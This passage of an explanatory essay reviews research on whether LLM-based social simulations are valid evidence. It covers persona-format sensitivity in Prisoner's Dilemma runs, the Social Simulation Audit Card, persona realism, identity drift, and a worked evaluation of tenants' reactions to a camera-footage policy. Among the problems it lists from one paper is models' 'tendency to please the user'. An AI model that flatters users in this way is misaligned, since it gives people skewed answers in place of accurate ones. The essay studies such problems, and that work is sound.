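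The field has grown quickly. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that most checked averages, while fewer checked how much the answers varied. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (Puelma Touzel et al., 2026), a position paper at ICML, warns that people may use untested simulators for high-stakes decisions. It calls for the field to pause its expansion and agree on shared benchmarks, open data and repeatable evaluation methods.

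Another position paper from the same conference, *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026), distinguishes predicting experimental results from replacing human participants, which also requires capturing the process behind their behaviour. This distinction explains how simulations can forecast the effects of many experiments but fail when researchers reword the prompt or repeat the test later.

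### What one run can show

Most of the papers in Larooij and Törnberg's review relied on a single run. Li and Tao similarly complain that researchers present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism and seldom report how much the results vary.

Suppose a simulated tenants' meeting ends with a petition against the cameras. By the usual 95% standard, one such run rules out only that petitions occur in fewer than 5% of runs. Thirty petitions in thirty independent runs would rule out any rate below about 90%, because 0.9 multiplied by itself thirty times is about 0.04. Adding agents to a single run does not replace repeating it, because the agents influence one another, and a persuasive agent that speaks first could sway the whole meeting.

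Repetition costs money. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of 100 agents that each interact ten times in each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. At June 2025 prices, a run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values of each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 and $100,000 respectively. (The article gives the second total as half a million dollars, but its own prices imply $100,000.)

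Repeated runs remove only the effect of chance. If all runs present the persona the same way, they will share any error that this presentation causes.

### The same persona in a different layout

Ye, Cao and colleagues measured such errors in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026). In one of their simulations, two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

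The researchers described a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, writing the persona as a paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table and intending the meaning to stay the same. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. A researcher who tried only one layout could have concluded that such agents almost always cooperate, or that they usually don't.

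The researchers also changed the format in which agents saw the results of earlier rounds and the description of the game, for example by calling the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions in the October paper, in percentage points. Each version had 30 runs.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
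|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The layout had a statistically significant effect on all four models, while the format of the history significantly affected only GPT-5.2. A team that tested only DeepSeek would have missed most of the problem. The program counted any answer it couldn't read as a defection, so a layout that produced more unreadable answers would have made the models look less cooperative. This may have affected the sizes of the differences.

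Interaction between the agents can magnify the effect. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against four simple programmed opponents, compared with 75 points when two agents played each other. One agent's defection probably provokes the other to defect in later rounds. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini, but shrank by about 9 points for DeepSeek.

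In the other simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation interacted on a social network for 15 rounds. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the personas from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action as before, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time. But they responded to the same post only 55.1% of the time, and they interacted more with agents who disagreed with them. Anyone who compared only the types of action would have missed these differences.

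### The Social Simulation Audit Card

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers run such tests before they draw conclusions, and record them on a Social Simulation Audit Card. It has five steps:

1. *State the claim.* Say what the simulation is supposed to show, what role it plays as evidence, how far the conclusion should generalise, and which result must stay the same for the claim to hold.
2. *Classify the possible changes.* Some alter the simulated system, such as its network or its rules. Others alter only how the model sees that system, such as the layout of a persona. For each one, decide whether it corresponds to something that matters in the social situation.
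3. *Register the tests.* Before looking at the results, list the versions, models and number of runs, and decide how much the result may vary.
4. *Report the sensitivity.* Give the size and uncertainty of each effect. Statistical significance alone does not settle whether the claim survives.
5. *Limit the claim.* Give it one of four verdicts, which applies only to the conditions tested.

A claim is *robust* if it holds under every change, provided the tests were broad and precise enough. It is *scope-limited* if it holds only under some socially meaningful conditions, and *implementation-sensitive* if a socially meaningless choice substantially changes it. It is *inconclusive* if the tests can't show which of these applies.

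The claim that GPT-5.2's agents cooperate stably is implementation-sensitive, because it depends on bullet-point formatting, which has no role in any theory of cooperation. In the social network, Ye and colleagues also varied how often like-minded agents were connected at the start. The share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46% in the least clustered network to 54% in the other two. Since real networks also differ in this way, the May paper classified the claim that an echo chamber forms as scope-limited.

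The October paper called the same claim inconclusive because changes in the clustering's strength didn't establish whether it crossed a stated threshold for an echo chamber. The two verdicts show why researchers have to set the threshold before they see the results.

The audits also need repeating. In May, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five significantly increased clustering, while making more agents active in each round had no significant effect. In October, only making more agents active had a significant effect. The October analysis used stricter tests, but that can't be the only reason for the change, because on one measure the estimated effect of showing more posts fell from 0.030 to 0.001.

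Step 2 is also open to dispute. Ye and colleagues treat the proportion of active agents as socially meaningless for their claim, but how often people log on could well affect whether an echo chamber forms. A robust result may still not hold for people. If every model and layout exaggerated tenants' willingness to compromise, the simulation would pass the audit, so Ye and colleagues require separate human evidence for any claim about people.

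### Personas and social ties

Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, compared their agents with people. They simulated a Twitter-like network of 500 agents, using GPT-4o mini and personas made from an American election survey. A persona might include "You are a strong Democrat", a vote for Joe Biden in 2020, and lists of people and institutions the agent loves or hates. They ran each version of the simulation ten times, for 5,000 steps each time.

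With full personas, agents formed almost no links across party lines, whereas in data from real Twitter users, 20 to 33% of links crossed them. The researchers then removed the lists of loves and hates, the party label and the past vote, one after another. Removing them only from the agents' public profiles made no significant difference. Removing the lists and the party label from the personas themselves significantly increased links between Democrats and Republicans, and removing the vote increased them further. The agents still had their liberal or conservative outlook and their views on which problems mattered.

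Political identity affects real friendships, so by the Audit Card's rules some sensitivity to it is reasonable. But the comparison with Twitter reveals a fault, because including the statements made the network less like a human one, even though they came from people's own survey answers. Michailidis and Santos conclude that the model treats a description as an instruction. A person who hates the other party's leader may still follow a colleague who votes for him, but an agent whose persona mentions the hatred seems to act on it every time.

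The model is old and the results are preliminary, but they give some reason not to assume that a more detailed persona is more accurate. If the tenant's persona says "You distrust your landlord", her agent might reject an offer that she would welcome.

### Personas that change during a long run

In a long simulation, an agent may also rewrite its own persona. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls this *identity drift* and uses a simulation built to measure it. Twenty-five agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, live on a grid where they die if they run out of water. Each has a fixed original profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a current profile that it may edit.

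An agent scores each new memory for importance. When the total reaches a threshold, the agent reads both profiles and its most important memories, then decides whether to revise the current profile. The program also saves every profile at fixed intervals, so the measurements don't depend on when agents choose to revise. Drift is the difference between the original moral boundaries and the later ones.

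In nine runs of up to 300 steps, agents added 111 boundaries, 27 of which were about not deceiving themselves, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a separate test with runs of 40 steps, five of the 25 agents revised their profiles when the threshold was 40, two when it was 80 and one when it was 150. How much an agent's identity drifts therefore depends partly on the threshold, which has no obvious human counterpart.

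Ng and colleagues call the findings descriptive. The agents may have added such boundaries because of their experiences, because they saw two profiles side by side and took this as a hint to change, or because Claude's training favours moral language. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a run without personas, which they have not yet done. Agents that died early could not revise anything, and nobody checked whether the agents that did revise their boundaries then behaved differently.

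Identity drift differs from simulation drift, in which small errors in opinions accumulate from round to round, but a long run could have both. If the landlord simulated a year of tenants' meetings, he would need to check regularly that each agent still had the persona he gave it.

### Less evidence for exploratory work

The May paper sorts claims into three levels. An exploratory claim suggests a possibility worth studying and needs only modest checks, such as trying a few different prompts and models. A claim about why something happens needs more checks, and a claim about what a policy would do needs the most, because someone may act on it. Ye and colleagues also use these levels to answer the objection that full audits cost too much for small teams.

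*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that simulations are already good enough for cautious use in pilot and exploratory studies. Its best evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error.

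Anthis and colleagues also list five problems that researchers must solve before wider use: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-looking results produced by unhuman mechanisms, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. In one game, players ask for between 11 and 20 points and get 20 more if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. The models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. Anthis and colleagues think all five problems are tractable, and suggest richer personas, training on social science data, and asking a model to predict as an expert instead of playing a role.

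Larooij and Törnberg are much more sceptical, but they too think these simulations may be most useful in early, exploratory work. At that stage, missing an interesting possibility can be worse than raising a false one. If an agent suggests that tenants will worry about cameras filming their children, the landlord can add a question about it to his survey, and if the suggestion is wrong, he has only asked one unnecessary question.

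### A worked evaluation: keeping footage for two days

Suppose a company tells the landlord, "These agents show how tenants would react if you kept camera footage for only two days." The evaluation below is an illustration with invented sample sizes, results and payments.

The claim is too vague to test as it stands. It could mean that the agents show how far average support would move, which tenants would change their minds, or why they would. The researchers test each meaning separately and limit all three to tenants in buildings like the landlord's.

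**Human data.** The researchers recruit 450 tenants from similar buildings. Each gives a short interview about the cameras, rates their support from 1 to 10 and rates their reasons from 1 to 5. A week later, the researchers randomly divide the tenants into three groups of 150. One group rereads the original proposal, which gives no time limit for keeping footage. The second reads that the landlord will keep footage for two days, and the third reads that he will keep it for two years. All the tenants then rate their support and reasons again. Two weeks later, they answer the same questions again, which gives the test-retest ceiling.

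The group that rereads the proposal shows how much ratings change when nothing else changes. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 2 × √(1/150 + 1/150), or 0.23. The study can therefore measure the average effect of the limit to within about 0.45 points.

The researchers build an agent for each tenant using only the first session. Each agent reads the same version of the proposal as its tenant and gives new ratings.

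One baseline predicts that every tenant will repeat their first rating. A second adds the average change in a pilot survey of 30 other tenants to each first rating. A third uses agents that have the first ratings and demographic details but no interview.

In one version of the cross-person control, the researchers swap the interviews between tenants but leave each agent its own tenant's ratings. Any loss of accuracy must then come from swapping the interviews. The two-year limit controls for agreeableness, since an agent that softens whenever the landlord announces a limit will soften here too.

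**Perturbations.** The researchers write each persona as prose, a list and a table, describe the limit as either "two days" or "48 hours", and use three models. They run each of the 18 resulting versions ten times. None of these choices should matter to a tenant. Whether the landlord or a court guarantees the limit could matter, so testing that would require another group of tenants.

Before they see any results, the researchers write down what would refute each claim.

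| What the agents are supposed to show | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| How far average support moves | The effect of the limit on the agents differs from its effect on the tenants by more than 1 point |
| Which tenants change their minds | A simple rule predicts individual ratings at least as well, or swapping the interviews makes no difference |
| Why they change their minds | Tenants who cited privacy soften and those who cited rent do not, but both groups' agents soften equally |

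Suppose the two-day limit raises tenants' support by 1.5 points compared with the group that reread the original, and raises the agents' support by 1.9. The difference is 0.4, with a margin of roughly 0.45 either way, so the whole range lies within the 1-point tolerance and the claim about the average holds. If the pilot survey of 30 tenants had come closer to the tenants' result than the agents did, the claim would still be true, but the landlord would have little reason to use the agents.

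The two-year limit then lowers tenants' support by 1.2 points but raises the agents' by 0.3. This 1.5-point difference is well outside the tolerance, even allowing for the margin. The agents seem to treat a limit of any length as a concession. Their forecast for two days was close, but the landlord can't use them to find out whether tenants would accept seven.

The Audit Card adds the condition that a result should hold across versions. If the 18 versions estimated the effect of the two-day limit at between 1.2 and 2.0 points, the claim about the average would be robust within the conditions tested. If the versions with a table gave 3.1, the claim would be implementation-sensitive, even though the company's preferred version gave the right answer.

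The claim about reasons needs the most data. If 60 tenants in the two-day group mainly cite privacy and 30 mainly cite rent, the difference between their changes has a margin of error of almost 0.9 points, so the study could detect only a large difference.

### What the evaluation costs

Running the agents costs much less than paying the tenants. Running 18 versions ten times each with 450 agents produces 81,000 answers. If each answer takes 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 200 of output, the total is about $600 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Larooij and Törnberg quote. Paying 450 tenants $20 each costs $9,000, before staff time.

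Surveying the 100 tenants in the landlord's building might cost $500, and the answers would come from the people he needs to persuade. The evaluation costs as much as about 19 such surveys, so it makes sense only if he or the company will use the agents many times.

The agents are hard to reuse because each new building requires interviews with its tenants, and the interviewer could simply ask about the two-day limit. The agents save money only if new questions come up after the interviews, or if agents built without interviews are accurate enough. If the next question is about electronic locks, the landlord will also need to ask at least a sample of tenants to check that the agents are still accurate.
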